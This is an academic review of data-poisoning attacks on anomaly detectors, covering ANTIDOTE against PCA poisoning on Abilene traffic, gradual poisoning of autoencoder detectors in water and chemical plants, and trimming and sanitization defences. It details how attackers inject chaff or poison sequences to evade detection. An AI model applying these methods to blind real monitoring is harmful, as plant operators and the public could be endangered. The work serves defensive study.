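In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) used six months of Abilene traffic from 2004, in five-minute intervals, with 144 flows and 54 link counts. They poisoned week 20, trained the detector on it and simulated floods in week 21. They chose those weeks because the unpoisoned detector missed the fewest attacks on them. They tried a flood in every flow at each of the week's 2,016 intervals, or about 290,000 attacks for each level of poisoning.

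Before poisoning, 99% of the flows had a median residual rate above 1, and the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. But the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles had residual rates so low that an attacker could have flooded them undetected without poisoning the detector first.

When chaff raised the average traffic on the attacked links by 10%, the miss rate rose to 28% for the locally informed attacker and 38% for the globally informed one. The uninformed attacker gained the least. With 30% more traffic, the globally informed attacker evaded detection more than 90% of the time, but Nelson points out that an increase that large is likely to attract attention.

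In the group's first publication, the extended abstract *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues reported a miss rate of 24% after a 10% increase in traffic, compared with 28% in the later work. The miss rate on clean data was 4%, which matches the later 3.67% after rounding. The lower figure under attack may come from the chaff formula, because the 2008 version raises the difference from the mean to the power θ without setting negative differences to zero. Nelson doesn't explain the change, however, and his thesis and the 2009 paper give the later figures.

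Lowering the threshold would not repair the poisoned detector. At 10% chaff, the tradeoff between attacks caught and false alarms was worse at every useful threshold, and at 20% the detector was close to random guessing. Keeping more principal components didn't help either, according to the 2008 abstract. The defence therefore has to stop the chaff from turning the subspace.

### Weekly schedules

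An increase of 10% in a single week might be conspicuous, so the group also tested gradual poisoning. Each week, the detector went through self-filtered retraining on the previous week's traffic. The attacker used the locally informed method and multiplied the poisoning by 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 or 1.15 each week.

These tests used simulated traffic with stable weekly patterns because the real Abilene data changed so much that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without poisoning. Nelson argues that stable traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so an attack that works there should also work on real networks. That is plausible, but the tests don't show how well any defence would cope with real drift.

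The following table sets the ordinary detector beside ANTIDOTE, the group's replacement for it:

| Weekly factor | Floods missed, ordinary detector | Chaff it rejected | Floods missed, ANTIDOTE | Chaff it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | rises slowly over many weeks | about 5% | under 20% after 10 weeks | about 9% |
| 1.02 | over 50% after 10 weeks | about 5% | under 20% after 10 weeks | about 9% |
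| 1.05 | 50% after 3 weeks | about 5% | peaks within a few weeks, then falls | rises over time |
| 1.15 | over 70% after 3 weeks | high at first, about 5% after a month | peaks within a few weeks, then falls | most of it within a few weeks |

The filter did almost nothing to protect the ordinary detector. On the fastest schedule, it caught much of the chaff in the early weeks, but enough got through to rotate the subspace, and after that the filter accepted nearly all the chaff.

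*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, an abstract published in 2009, reports that gradual attacks use significantly less chaff but take moderately longer. How much less depends on what the weekly growth rate measures, which Nelson describes in one place as the growth of the chaff and in another as the growth of traffic on the attacked links. If it is the latter, three weeks at 5% reach a 50% miss rate with the links carrying about 16% more traffic than normal, while a single week of poisoning needed about 18% more. The peak is then only slightly lower, and the attacker gains mainly because no week differs from the one before by more than 5%. An operator who compared each week with traffic from months earlier would see most of the increase.

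### Replacing variance with a median

Variance gives distant points great influence because it squares their distances. In the worked example, a tenth of the points supplied 3.6 of the total variance of 4.5. The median absolute deviation measures spread differently. It takes the distance of each value from the median and then the median of those distances:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_i\,\big|\,x_i-\operatorname{median}_j x_j\,\big| .$$

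The median absolute deviation, multiplied by 1.4826, equals the standard deviation for Gaussian data. A point that is already far from the median can move ten times further away without changing the median absolute deviation.

Nelson and his colleagues adopted PCA-GRID, an algorithm by Croux and others that looks for the directions along which the data have the largest median absolute deviation. It first centres the data on the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. No efficient formula gives the best direction, so the algorithm starts with a candidate, tries a range of angles between it and each coordinate axis in turn, keeps the best, and repeats the search over narrower angles. It then removes the data's spread along that direction and looks for the next. The search is only approximate. The resistance to outliers comes from the median absolute deviation,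 which an attacker can't push to arbitrary values without controlling half of the data.

In the worked example, the poisoned data have a scaled median absolute deviation of 1.75 along the first axis and 1.13 along the second, so the two axes keep their order. The deviation is largest about 14 degrees from the first axis, because tilting towards the attack points places them just beyond the median distance and raises the median slightly. With this tilt, the flood at 10 still has a residual of 9.7. If the attacker moves the points out from 6 to 60, the tilt shrinks to about 1.5 degrees, whereas ordinary principal components would flip as before.

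The threshold needs the same treatment, because the Q-statistic depends on variances. It also fitted the new residuals badly. Nelson found that their distribution had heavier tails than a Gaussian and that the Q-statistic set the threshold for PCA-GRID far too low, so that it would have flagged too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE combines PCA-GRID with a threshold from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails:

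$$Q_L = m + b\,\ln\frac{1}{2\beta} .$$

Here $m$ is the median of the squared residuals in the training data, and $b$ is proportional to their median absolute deviation. For β = 0.001, the threshold is $m + 6.2b$. In the example, poisoning raises the mean squared residual along the original second axis from 1 to 4.5, but raises the median only from 0.45 to 0.58. Attack points can therefore do much less to widen the filter for the next round.

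### ANTIDOTE on poisoned and clean traffic

In the single-week tests, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the ordinary detector at every level of locally informed chaff. Where the ordinary detector missed 28%, ANTIDOTE still missed about 14%, nearly four times the ordinary detector's miss rate on clean data. The improvement looks larger when measured over all possible thresholds. With 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE's curve of attacks caught against false alarms stayed close to ideal, while the ordinary detector's moved well towards the line for random guessing. ANTIDOTE did better on most of the 144 flows, and where it did worse, both detectors were nearly perfect.

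On clean traffic, the ordinary detector was slightly better, though Nelson calls the difference insignificant. ANTIDOTE overtook it with as little as 5% chaff. Even without poisoning, the robust subspace had the advantage of high residual rates on nearly every flow, including the two between Chicago and Los Angeles that the ordinary detector left exposed. Its main drawback was extra computation, since it replaces a standard calculation with a search for directions.

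In the weekly tests, the chaff on the two faster schedules became large before it had rotated the subspace far, so ANTIDOTE began to reject it and the miss rate fell again. On the slower schedules, the miss rate kept rising slowly, though it seemed to level off eventually. A patient attacker still gains something, but needs many more weeks.

### Attacks designed for the robust detector

The globally informed attacker was the strongest of the three against the ordinary detector but the weakest against ANTIDOTE, because its chaff was close to optimal for increasing variance, which ANTIDOTE doesn't measure. The uninformed attacker was equally effective against both detectors. Nelson attributes this to random chaff shifting about half of the data by the same amount, which leaves two clusters and no easy way for any method to tell which is the original.

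This result should make one cautious about the headline comparison. The chaff in these experiments wasn't designed to defeat the median absolute deviation, and Nelson lists the worst-case attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question. The worked example suggests what such an attack might look like. If the attacker moves the same tenth of the points inwards, to ±1.7, the points pass the original filter easily and don't turn the ordinary principal component at all. But the direction with the largest median absolute deviation now lies about 45 degrees from the first axis, and the flood at 10 has a residual of only 7. Many unremarkable points can affect a median more than a few extreme ones. The calculation shows that a detector can resist huge outliers and still be vulnerable to another attack that uses the same share of the data. It covers only two dimensions and assumes the attacker can place points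 exactly, so it doesn't show that this attack would work in real traffic.

Nelson also left distributed poisoning, in which chaff enters at several points, to future work. The evaluation covered one network and one flood size, taken from earlier work on Abilene. Every flow received a flood of that size, though it may be an ordinary surge for a large flow and enormous for a small one.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (2019) considers an adversary who can modify the data matrix and wants to move the subspace learned by ordinary principal component analysis as far as possible. It derives the best rank-one change, in which every row receives a multiple of the same pattern, and shows that an adversary who isn't limited to rank-one changes can move the subspace further. Chaff along one flow is a rank-one change, because it always adds to the same links in the same proportions.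 An attacker who coordinates several flows might therefore do more damage than the Abilene experiments measured, although an attacker who can only add traffic is still much more limited than one who can edit the data.

*Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016) gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which its method recovers the true subspace from poisoned data. This is a stronger kind of result than an experiment with three attack strategies, but the method predicts a numerical outcome and doesn't retrain on data it has accepted. *Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021) applies another form of robust principal components to smart-home readings. It splits the data into a low-rank part, which it treats as genuine, and a sparse part that contains large errors in a few entries. The paper notes that robust principal components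 require a lot of computation, and it uses a faster algorithm. In a backbone network, chaff on one flow has rank one, so a method that treats low-rank structure as genuine could keep the chaff as part of normal traffic. Autoencoders can be thought of as nonlinear versions of principal-component detectors. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studies an attacker who optimises poisoning directly against a retrained autoencoder, and ANTIDOTE's evaluation did not include this kind of test.

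## Autoencoder detectors in industrial control systems

No formula gives the number of injected points needed to poison an autoencoder, because its normal region has no simple shape. The evidence comes from experiments, mostly on industrial control systems, the computer networks that run waterworks, power stations and chemical plants.

In such a plant, a small computer called a programmable logic controller reads the sensors and operates the pumps and valves. If an attacker makes the level sensor of a full tank report a low level, the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. The detector is meant to flag a reported level that doesn't fit the other signals.

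### Reconstructing the state of a plant

The detector takes a short sequence of consecutive readings from several sensors and actuators, compresses it and rebuilds it. To do this well, the network has to learn how the signals depend on one another, for example that a tank fills when its inlet valve is open. At each moment $k$, the detector computes the largest error over all the signals,

$$r_k = \max_j\,\lvert \hat{x}_{k,j}-x_{k,j}\rvert ,$$

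where $x_{k,j}$ is the reading of signal $j$ and $\hat{x}_{k,j}$ its reconstruction. It raises an alarm only if this error exceeds a threshold τ at every one of the last $W$ moments. This prevents false alarms from brief spikes, but it also means that one well-reconstructed moment in every $W$ is enough to avoid an alarm. Most of the experiments below scale each signal's normal range to a width of 1 and set τ to 0.2, so the detector tolerates an error of a fifth of the range.

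A plant's normal readings also drift over time, so operators retrain these detectors on recent readings that the detectors themselves have filtered. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites a case in which a detector trained on one recording of a testbed was useless on a second recording of the same testbed because the data had drifted between the two.

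### What the poison has to satisfy

The attacker in these studies controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including its weights and retraining schedule. The false readings go to both the controller and the detector. The attacker has a target signal $X^a$ in mind, such as a full tank that appears to be nearly empty, and looks for a set of poison sequences $P$ that solves

$$\min_P\; L(X^a, w^*) \quad\text{where}\quad w^* = \arg\min_w\, L(T\cup P,\, w),$$

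with the conditions that neither $P$ nor a set of clean validation data raises an alarm. Here $L$ is the reconstruction error, $T$ the existing training data and $w^*$ the weights after retraining. The attacker can influence the weights only through the data, so every candidate poison has to be judged by what training does with it.

The condition on clean data keeps the operator from noticing a rise in false alarms. It doesn't require the poisoned detector to still catch other attacks, and the experiments didn't test whether it did.

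Poisoning is also harder because the sequences overlap. If the detector processes 20 time steps at a time, each false reading appears in 20 sequences and has to look plausible alongside the readings before and after it. A poison sequence therefore has to follow the signal's usual pattern for at least one full cycle. The counts below are of these whole sequences, each of which can contain hundreds of readings.

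The attacker's share ν also works differently here, because an attacker who controls a sensor supplies all of its readings for as long as they like. Honest readings come only from other sensors, and they make the false readings harder to reconcile with the rest of the plant.

### Two ways of finding it

The first method, back-gradient optimization, works backwards through training. A network learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its error, and the attacker can approximately undo these adjustments. At each step, the attacker calculates how a small change in the poison would have changed the weights. The attacker adds up these effects to find which way to alter each poison reading so that the retrained network reconstructs the target better, then moves the poison that way and tests it. If it raises an alarm, the attacker injects the last version that didn't and continues with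 smaller steps.

The second method, interpolation, is much simpler. The attacker starts from a clean signal and tries a sequence halfway between it and the target. If that raises an alarm, the attacker tries a shorter step. Once a sequence passes, the attacker injects it, waits for the detector to retrain, and takes the next step from there. Retraining a network can also change what it accepts far from the points it was trained on.

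With either method, the attacker adds some clean sequences if the poisoned detector starts to flag clean data.

### Two opposite conclusions

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, released in February 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai tested both methods on artificial waves and on ten attacks recorded at SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. When the detector processed each wave whole, interpolation could hide distortions of up to 0.4 in waves ranging from −1 to 1, but hiding the largest required more poisoned data than there was original training data. When the detector processed short overlapping sequences, neither method could hide any significant attack that pushed the wave above its normal peak.

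For SWaT, the detector modelled the attacked sensor and one related signal, two moments at a time. Neither method could hide any of the ten attacks at full strength, so Kravchik and Shabtai scaled the attacks down. Four then got past the detector. One was already below the threshold without any poison, and the other three needed one or two poison sequences. Adding two more signals to the model stopped those three, and lowering τ to 0.1 stopped the fourth. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of this kind resist poisoning better than neural networks for malware or images. They tested only detectors of this kind, so the comparison relies on other people's experiments with different attacks.

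Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai first released their paper that December, and it reports that the same two methods succeeded. They used seven of the ten SWaT attacks, all on tank-level sensors, and allowed up to 300 search steps for each:

| Readings per sequence | Attacks hidden by interpolation | Poison sequences needed | Attacks hidden by back-gradient | Poison sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
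| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

These results use a stricter threshold of 0.1 for three of the attacks. Two of the three were too easy to hide at 0.2, where one or two poison sequences were enough at any sequence length.

The lowest counts probably depend as much on the detector as on the attack. A detector that accepts anything within 0.2 of its stored data would need at least four poison sequences before it accepted a target one unit away. If one sequence is enough, the autoencoder was presumably reconstructing most of the false signal before the poisoning. Kravchik and colleagues give this as the main reason the two easy attacks succeeded so quickly.

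Poisoning took more effort on artificial waves. With back-gradient optimization, an attack at the wave's trough could reach 0.9 of the normal range, but it needed 12 to 85 poison sequences, and the original training set was only as long as ten such sequences. Attacks at the peak reached no more than 0.5 of that range with either method.

### What changed between February and December

| | February 2020 | December 2020 |
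|---|---|---|
| SWaT targets | ten recorded attacks, at reduced strength | seven attacks, recreated on clean data |
| Signals in the model | two, or four in some tests | three or four |
| Readings per sequence | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Threshold | 0.2, and 0.1 in one test | 0.2, and 0.1 for three attacks |
| Network output | no limit described | limited to between −1 and 1 |
| Search limit | none stated | 300 steps |

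Most of these changes should have made poisoning harder. Longer sequences generally required more poison on SWaT, and the limit on the output restricts what the network can learn to reconstruct. Dropping three attacks raised the success rate, since two of them lowered a flow sensor's reading far below its normal range, but it can't explain why the other seven now succeeded.

The results for two attacks on the first tank's level sensor, numbers 33 and 36, can be compared fairly directly because the February and December experiments used the same four signals, two readings per sequence and a threshold of 0.2. Neither method could hide even a weak version in February, but in December both hid a change as large as the sensor's entire normal range, using one or two poison sequences.

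The most likely explanation is how the researchers built the targets. In February they used the recorded attacks. The plant had reacted to those attacks, so other signals had changed too, and the researchers didn't know what the attacked sensor would otherwise have read. In December they altered one sensor in clean training data and left the other signals at values the detector had been trained on. The attacker could therefore start from clean data and only had to make the detector accept a change in one signal. But the network's output layer and training had also changed, and no experiment varied these factors one at a time. The December paper doesn't discuss the earlier result.

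If this explanation is right, each paper has an important limitation. In the first, the attacker must hide a whole disturbance after it has occurred. The second omits the disturbance that a false reading causes in a working plant.

### Poisoning a plant that reacts

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, the longer study by Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), begins by repeating the static tests on two more water systems. On BATADAL, a simulated distribution network, interpolation hid the attack at all four sequence lengths, using one to eight poison sequences. On WADI, a physical testbed, it succeeded at three of the four lengths, using one to three poison sequences. Back-gradient optimization also succeeded in seven of these eight tests, but needed up to 135 poison sequences.

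They then attacked a running simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that engineers use as a standard test of control systems. The plant has 41 measurements and 12 controls. The attacker falsifies one sensor's readings to force a shutdown, preferably one triggered in another part of the plant after the false readings have stopped. In one case, the attacker inflates the reading for the flow out of a vessel for nearly three hours. The controller closes a valve to compensate, and liquid builds up behind it. When the readings become accurate again, the valve opens, the liquid rushes into the next vessel, and the safety system shuts the plant down.

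Poisoning the detector in an industrial plant is difficult because the controllers respond to every false reading. Their response changes the other signals that the detector watches, so poison that seemed harmless beforehand can raise an alarm or shut the plant down too early. Kravchik and colleagues therefore trained one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict shutdowns. They injected poison only when the predicted chance of a shutdown was low, typically below 40%, and then gave the plant time to recover. They launched the attack only when that chance was above 80%.

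With these additions, interpolation succeeded in all four attacks tested, using 11, 5, 4 and 4 poison sequences. The poisoned detector raised no alarm in three cases, and in the fourth it raised one just before the shutdown, after the false readings had ended. Back-gradient optimization was too erratic to use.

The attacks used few injections but required a great deal of preparation. To train the shutdown predictors, the researchers collected between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases per attack. An attacker without an accurate simulator would have to experiment on the plant itself, where failed attempts cause alarms and shutdowns. The detector monitored only three or four of the plant's 53 signals. If it had monitored all of them, the attacker would have needed to predict far more of the plant's response.

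### When the attacker doesn't know the detector

In 2022, Kravchik and colleagues also used artificial waves to test whether poison made for one detector works on another. They report that when the target detector was trained with a different algorithm, 40% of successful back-gradient attacks carried over if that algorithm was Momentum and 28% if it was Adam. Those percentages look too low. Their results table lists 16 successful attacks, of which 13 (81%) carried over to Momentum and 9 (56%) to Adam. The reported percentages come from dividing 13 and 9 by 32.

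Poison made for a detector that takes short sequences as input usually worked on one that takes longer sequences, but the reverse was seldom true. An attacker who doesn't know the sequence length should therefore assume a short one. But these tests added all the poison at once without filtering it, so they don't show that each sequence would have passed a filter.

None of 70 attacks prepared on an autoencoder got past a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in the sequence. The poison reduced the convolutional network's reconstruction error by about as much as the autoencoder's, but not below the threshold. Keeping the type of detector secret may therefore help, but the margin could be narrow.

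### Making the attack harder

The same study evaluates three defences first proposed in the 2021 paper. The simplest is to lower the detection threshold, τ. On SWaT, τ could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms, so setting it to 0.2 made attacks easier to hide without reducing false alarms. Lowering τ raised the number of poison sequences needed and eventually stopped some attacks. But at τ = 0.1, interpolation still hid two of the three attacks tested, whatever the sequence length.

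On SWaT, using longer sequences lowered the F1 score for catching attacks only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of 10 to 40. Longer sequences also generally made poisoning slower on SWaT. On artificial waves, however, the back-gradient attacker hid larger attacks from detectors with longer sequences than from the one that read two readings at a time, so an operator can't rely on sequence length alone.

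The third defence runs two autoencoders with different sequence lengths and raises an alarm if either detects an anomaly. On artificial waves, hiding an attack half the size of the normal range took 8 poison sequences against the short-sequence detector, 5 against the long-sequence detector, and 62 against both together. A slightly smaller attack took 5, 3 and 12 poison sequences, respectively. The combination delayed the attacker considerably but didn't stop either attack.

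The limit on the network's output gives a stronger guarantee. Normal data lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network can't output anything above 1. With a threshold of 0.2, a reading that stays above 1.2 therefore always raises an alarm, whatever the training data contained. The limit works like a cap on how far a centroid can move in total. The guarantee holds only while the sensor scaling stays fixed, and it doesn't cover false readings within the permitted range, such as a normal level reported for a full tank.

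### Contaminated archives

The most recent broad comparison of industrial detectors addresses a different problem. Ozbek and colleagues trained eleven detectors once, on SWaT archives that they had contaminated in three ways: by adding attack readings at random, by adding the attack readings closest to the average normal one, and by adding noise to normal readings. The amount ranged from 1 to 10% of the clean data. The following table gives each detector's F1 score with clean training data and the largest drop in any of the twelve conditions:

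| Detector | Clean F1 | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (reads sequences) | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder (reads single moments) | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal components | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | 0.771 | 0.007 |
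| Cluster-based detector | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The two autoencoders were among the best detectors on clean data, but both performed much worse than the principal components detector once the archive was contaminated. The autoencoder that reads sequences had its largest drop with only 1% of randomly chosen attack readings, while the other declined gradually, to about 0.57 at 10%. The added noise did little harm to any detector at the one strength tested.

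The experiment doesn't measure resistance to gradual poisoning, because the detectors don't filter their own training data and aren't retrained repeatedly. If the single-moment autoencoder trained on clean data had filtered the archive, it would have rejected about four in five of the readings that later poisoned it.

The experiment may also exaggerate the danger to detectors that take a single moment's readings as input. It split the recordings at random into training and test sets, so a contaminated training set could contain readings taken seconds before or after the attack readings in the test set. Old attacks in a real archive might look less like the next one.

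### Tests on network traffic

There is less evidence on network intrusion. Madani and Valjic (2018), in *Robustness of Deep Autoencoders in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, trained an autoencoder on 812,814 normal records from NSL-KDD, a collection of simulated network connections. They then retrained it on data it had classified itself, so attacks it missed entered the next training set. They report that its detection of attacks stayed more stable than that of a principal-component detector. The contamination consisted of existing attack records that nobody had optimised to shift the detector, so the result shows that retraining on its own mistakes affected the autoencoder less than it affected the principal-component detector.

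More recent work on deep network detectors has mostly studied other kinds of poisoning. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data. A backdoor makes a detector misjudge inputs that carry a particular trigger but barely affects its performance on other inputs, so ordinary tests can miss it. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* considers attackers who change the labels of training examples, but a detector trained only on normal data has no such labels. Neither attack has to get points past the detector's own filter in each round of retraining.

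No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Kravchik and colleagues' gradual attack on a deep detector that retrains on accepted network traffic.

### Where the resistance comes from

Kravchik and Shabtai offered two explanations for the resistance they found in February 2020. One was that their networks had few parameters, so an attacker couldn't adjust the response to one signal without spoiling the response to the others. The later results count against this, because the smallest networks, which read two moments at a time, were the easiest to poison on SWaT. Most attacks on them needed only one poison sequence. A network that reads four signals over 20 moments has 68,160 parameters, and attacks on networks with that sequence length usually needed more than one.

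Their other explanation was the physics that links a plant's signals. This has more support, but from the Tennessee Eastman simulation rather than the recorded data in which they first saw the effect. In a recording, the level can rise without the pumps responding, but in a working plant the attacker must predict the consequences of every poison. The attacker overcame this serious obstacle with a perfect simulator and full knowledge of the detector. It is still unknown how much the physics protects against an attacker without those advantages. Network traffic has no equivalent protection, because odd requests don't make a server physically unstable.

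The February failures may also be due to weak attacks. Both methods generate one poison sequence at a time, without optimizing across several rounds. Each has failed where the other succeeded. On SWaT attack 31, for example, back-gradient optimization failed at all four sequence lengths, while interpolation succeeded at all of them. A failed search therefore can't establish that a detector is safe. Kravchik and colleagues observed that, given unlimited time, their methods could make the detector accept any artificial target within the output limit.

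Time may be the attacker's main practical constraint. Many of the attacks on artificial waves needed more poison than there was original training data, and while the attacker injected that much, the plant could drift or an operator could notice. Computing the poison is less of an obstacle. Each search step took about 28 to 84 seconds on a rented server, so even 300 steps would finish within seven hours. Kravchik and colleagues concede that this is too slow to react to a plant in real time, but it is fast enough for a detector that retrains once a day, if the attacker can predict the plant's behaviour that far ahead.

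## Trimmed learning and data sanitization

Bounded updates limit how far a detector can move, whatever data it receives. An operator can also try to stop harmful points from influencing the fit. Trimmed learning fits a model while discarding the fraction of points that fit it worst, and data sanitization filters suspicious points out of the training set before fitting. Self-filtered retraining is a form of data sanitization that uses the current detector as the filter. To improve on it, a method would have to stop the harmful points that the current detector accepts.

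### Trimming a mean

The trimmed mean sorts the $n$ training values, discards the $g$ smallest and the $g$ largest, and averages the rest:

$$T=\frac{1}{n-2g}\sum_{j=g+1}^{n-g}x_{(j)} ,$$

where $x_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest value. A 10% two-sided trimmed mean of 100 values drops ten at each end.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to move the estimate arbitrarily far. A single point is enough to do this to the ordinary mean. For the 10% trimmed mean of 100 values, the attacker needs 11 points, because trimming removes only ten values from each end. For the median, the attacker needs half of the data.

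Iterative trimming works for models where the data points can't simply be ordered from smallest to largest. It fits the model to all the data, drops the worst-fitting fraction, and refits to the rest. It then scores every point again and repeats the process until the discarded set stops changing.

Suppose that a training set has 90 honest points from a standard normal distribution and ten attack points, all at the same position. The detector accepts anything within 2 of its centre. Treating the honest points as a perfect normal sample, the centre moves by these amounts:

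| Position of attack points | Mean | 10% two-sided trimmed mean | 10% iterative trimming | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

Trimming works very well against the points at 50. The two-sided trimmed mean still shifts a little because it removes ten legitimate points from the bottom along with the ten attack points from the top. However, a self-filtering detector would have rejected the points at 50 anyway. It accepts the points at 1.9, and against those the trimmed mean does no better than the plain mean.

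Iterative trimming makes the estimate worse. The attack points pull the first estimate to 0.19, which puts them 1.71 from the centre, while some honest points on the other side are further away. The procedure therefore drops mostly honest points, which moves the centre towards the attack points and makes more honest points fit badly. It ends up keeping all ten attack points and discarding ten honest ones. Self-filtered retraining loses honest data in the same way, which also helps the attacker.

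A threshold of 2 is tight, since it excludes almost 5% of honest points. With a threshold of 3.29, which excludes 0.1%, iterative trimming would remove nearly all attack points on the boundary. But the attacker could place them at 2.0 instead and move the centre by about 0.33, as much as points at 3.29 would move a plain mean.

Trimming is more useful as a replacement for the self-filter than as an addition to it. The operator can train from scratch in every round on all the new data, including points that the current detector rejects, and take the two-sided trimmed mean. The previous region then has no influence on the next one. If the attacker never supplies more than 10% of a round's data, the centre stays within about 0.21 of the honest mean, however many rounds the attack lasts, and it can follow honest drift without limit. A plain mean with the self-filter at 2 would settle about 0.31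 away, allowing for the honest points that the filter rejects. The gain is modest, and it depends on the attacker's share staying within 10% in every round, so a burst of attack points in a small batch could undo it.

### More dimensions, covariance and one-class models

For a centroid in several dimensions, the operator can trim each coordinate separately. The attacker can then shift every coordinate by about 0.213, for a total distance of up to $0.213\sqrt{250}$, or about 3.4, in 250 dimensions. A ball that excludes 0.1% of standard-normal data in 250 dimensions has a radius of about 18, so this is a displacement of 0.19 radii. By comparison, an attacker who supplies 10% of the data can displace a plain self-filtered centroid by only 0.11 radii at most. The attacker achieves the full shift against the trimmed centroid only if the direction to the target involves all the coordinates about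 equally.

Trimming by distance from the centre avoids this problem but may remove no attack points. If a tenth of the points lie on the boundary, 18 units from the honest centre, the mean moves 1.8 units towards them, which leaves them 16.2 units from it. About a third of the honest points are further away than that, because almost every point is far from the centre when there are so many dimensions. Dropping the furthest 10% therefore removes only honest points. This is a realistic possibility, since the web requests that Kloft and Laskov studied had about 250 important dimensions.

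Iterative trimming can also protect an estimate of covariance, which describes the spread of the data in each direction. It scores each point by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x)^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where μ is the current mean and Σ the current covariance. This is an ordinary squared distance after rescaling the data to have equal spread in all directions. In the two-axis example from the discussion of principal components, the attacker placed a tenth of the points at ±6 on an axis where honest data had a variance of 1. Even with the poisoned covariance, their squared distance is 8, and fewer than 1% of the honest points exceed it. One pass of 10% trimming would therefore remove most of the attack points, and a second would remove the rest.

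Trimming also removes legitimate extreme values. For a single normally distributed measurement, dropping the most extreme 10% of values reduces the estimated variance to 62% of its true value. A correction factor can fix this after one round, but if the system keeps only the remaining points for the next round, the estimated region shrinks each time.

A one-class model can use the same procedure, dropping the points with the worst scores and refitting. Its outlier allowance already has a similar effect. With 1,000 unfiltered training points and an allowance of 1%, 11 copies of a target guarantee that the model accepts it. Trimming 5% of the points first raises that number to 60, because trimming can discard 50 copies and the model can leave nine more outside its boundary. This increase is useful, but it protects only against an attacker who controls a small share of the data.

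### Ignoring large errors in a smart grid

Instead of discarding points, a robust loss function can limit how strongly a large error affects the fit. Squared error gives an error $s$ an influence proportional to $s$. The Huber loss caps that influence once $s$ reaches a chosen size β. The Cauchy loss,

$$M(s)=\beta^2\ln\!\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\beta^2}\right),$$

has an influence of $2\beta^2s/(\beta^2+s^2)$, which peaks at $s=\beta$ and then falls. At $s=10\beta$, the influence is 10β for squared error (taken as $s^2/2$), β for Huber and about 0.2β for Cauchy.

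Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022), in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested these losses on an anomaly detector for 200 household electricity meters. The detector tracks the ratio between two kinds of average consumption, adds up its deviations from the usual range over several days, and raises an alarm if the total crosses an upper or lower threshold. The researchers trained the thresholds on records from 2014 and 2015, in which 20 to 70% of the meters had poisoned readings during three months of 2014, and tested on records from 2016. Falsely low readings widened the thresholds on both sides, because they lowered the average that the detector used as its standard for the same months in other years.

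In every comparison the paper shows, the Cauchy loss limited the attacker's undetected gains at least as well as the alternatives did. But it caused more frequent false alarms when there was no attack. The expected gap between false alarms was 45.5 days with the Cauchy loss, compared with 364 days with squared or absolute error, the value the study assigns when there is only one false alarm. Meter poisoning lengthened the Cauchy gap to between 104 and 115 days, which suggests that the attack still widened the detector's thresholds.

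The experiment trained the thresholds only once. The attacker falsified readings from existing meters rather than adding data points, because every meter has to be registered with the utility. An attacker who poisoned the data gradually could avoid large errors altogether, so a loss that ignores only large errors would offer little protection.

### What a filter assumes

Sanitization works only if the poisoned data looks unusual, the filter compares it with clean data, and the filter removes enough of it. Gradual poisoning weakens all three assumptions.

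Poison is expected to look unusual because points resembling clean data should not change the model much. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes that common filters rely on poison lying far from clean data, and that attackers can defeat them by placing poisoned points near one another or by optimizing them to escape detection. In gradual poisoning, no single point has to change the model much, so none has to look unusual.

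Even if the operator started with clean data, the first successful injection contaminates a self-filter's standard of comparison. A standard fixed on trusted reference data avoids this but can't adapt to legitimate drift.

The amount removed has to match the attacker's share of the training set, which the operator doesn't know. A filter that drops 5% of the points leaves at least half of the poison if the attacker supplies 10%. Dropping more points removes rare but legitimate behaviour, and it doesn't help if the filter ranks legitimate points as more suspicious than poisoned ones, as in the iterative example.

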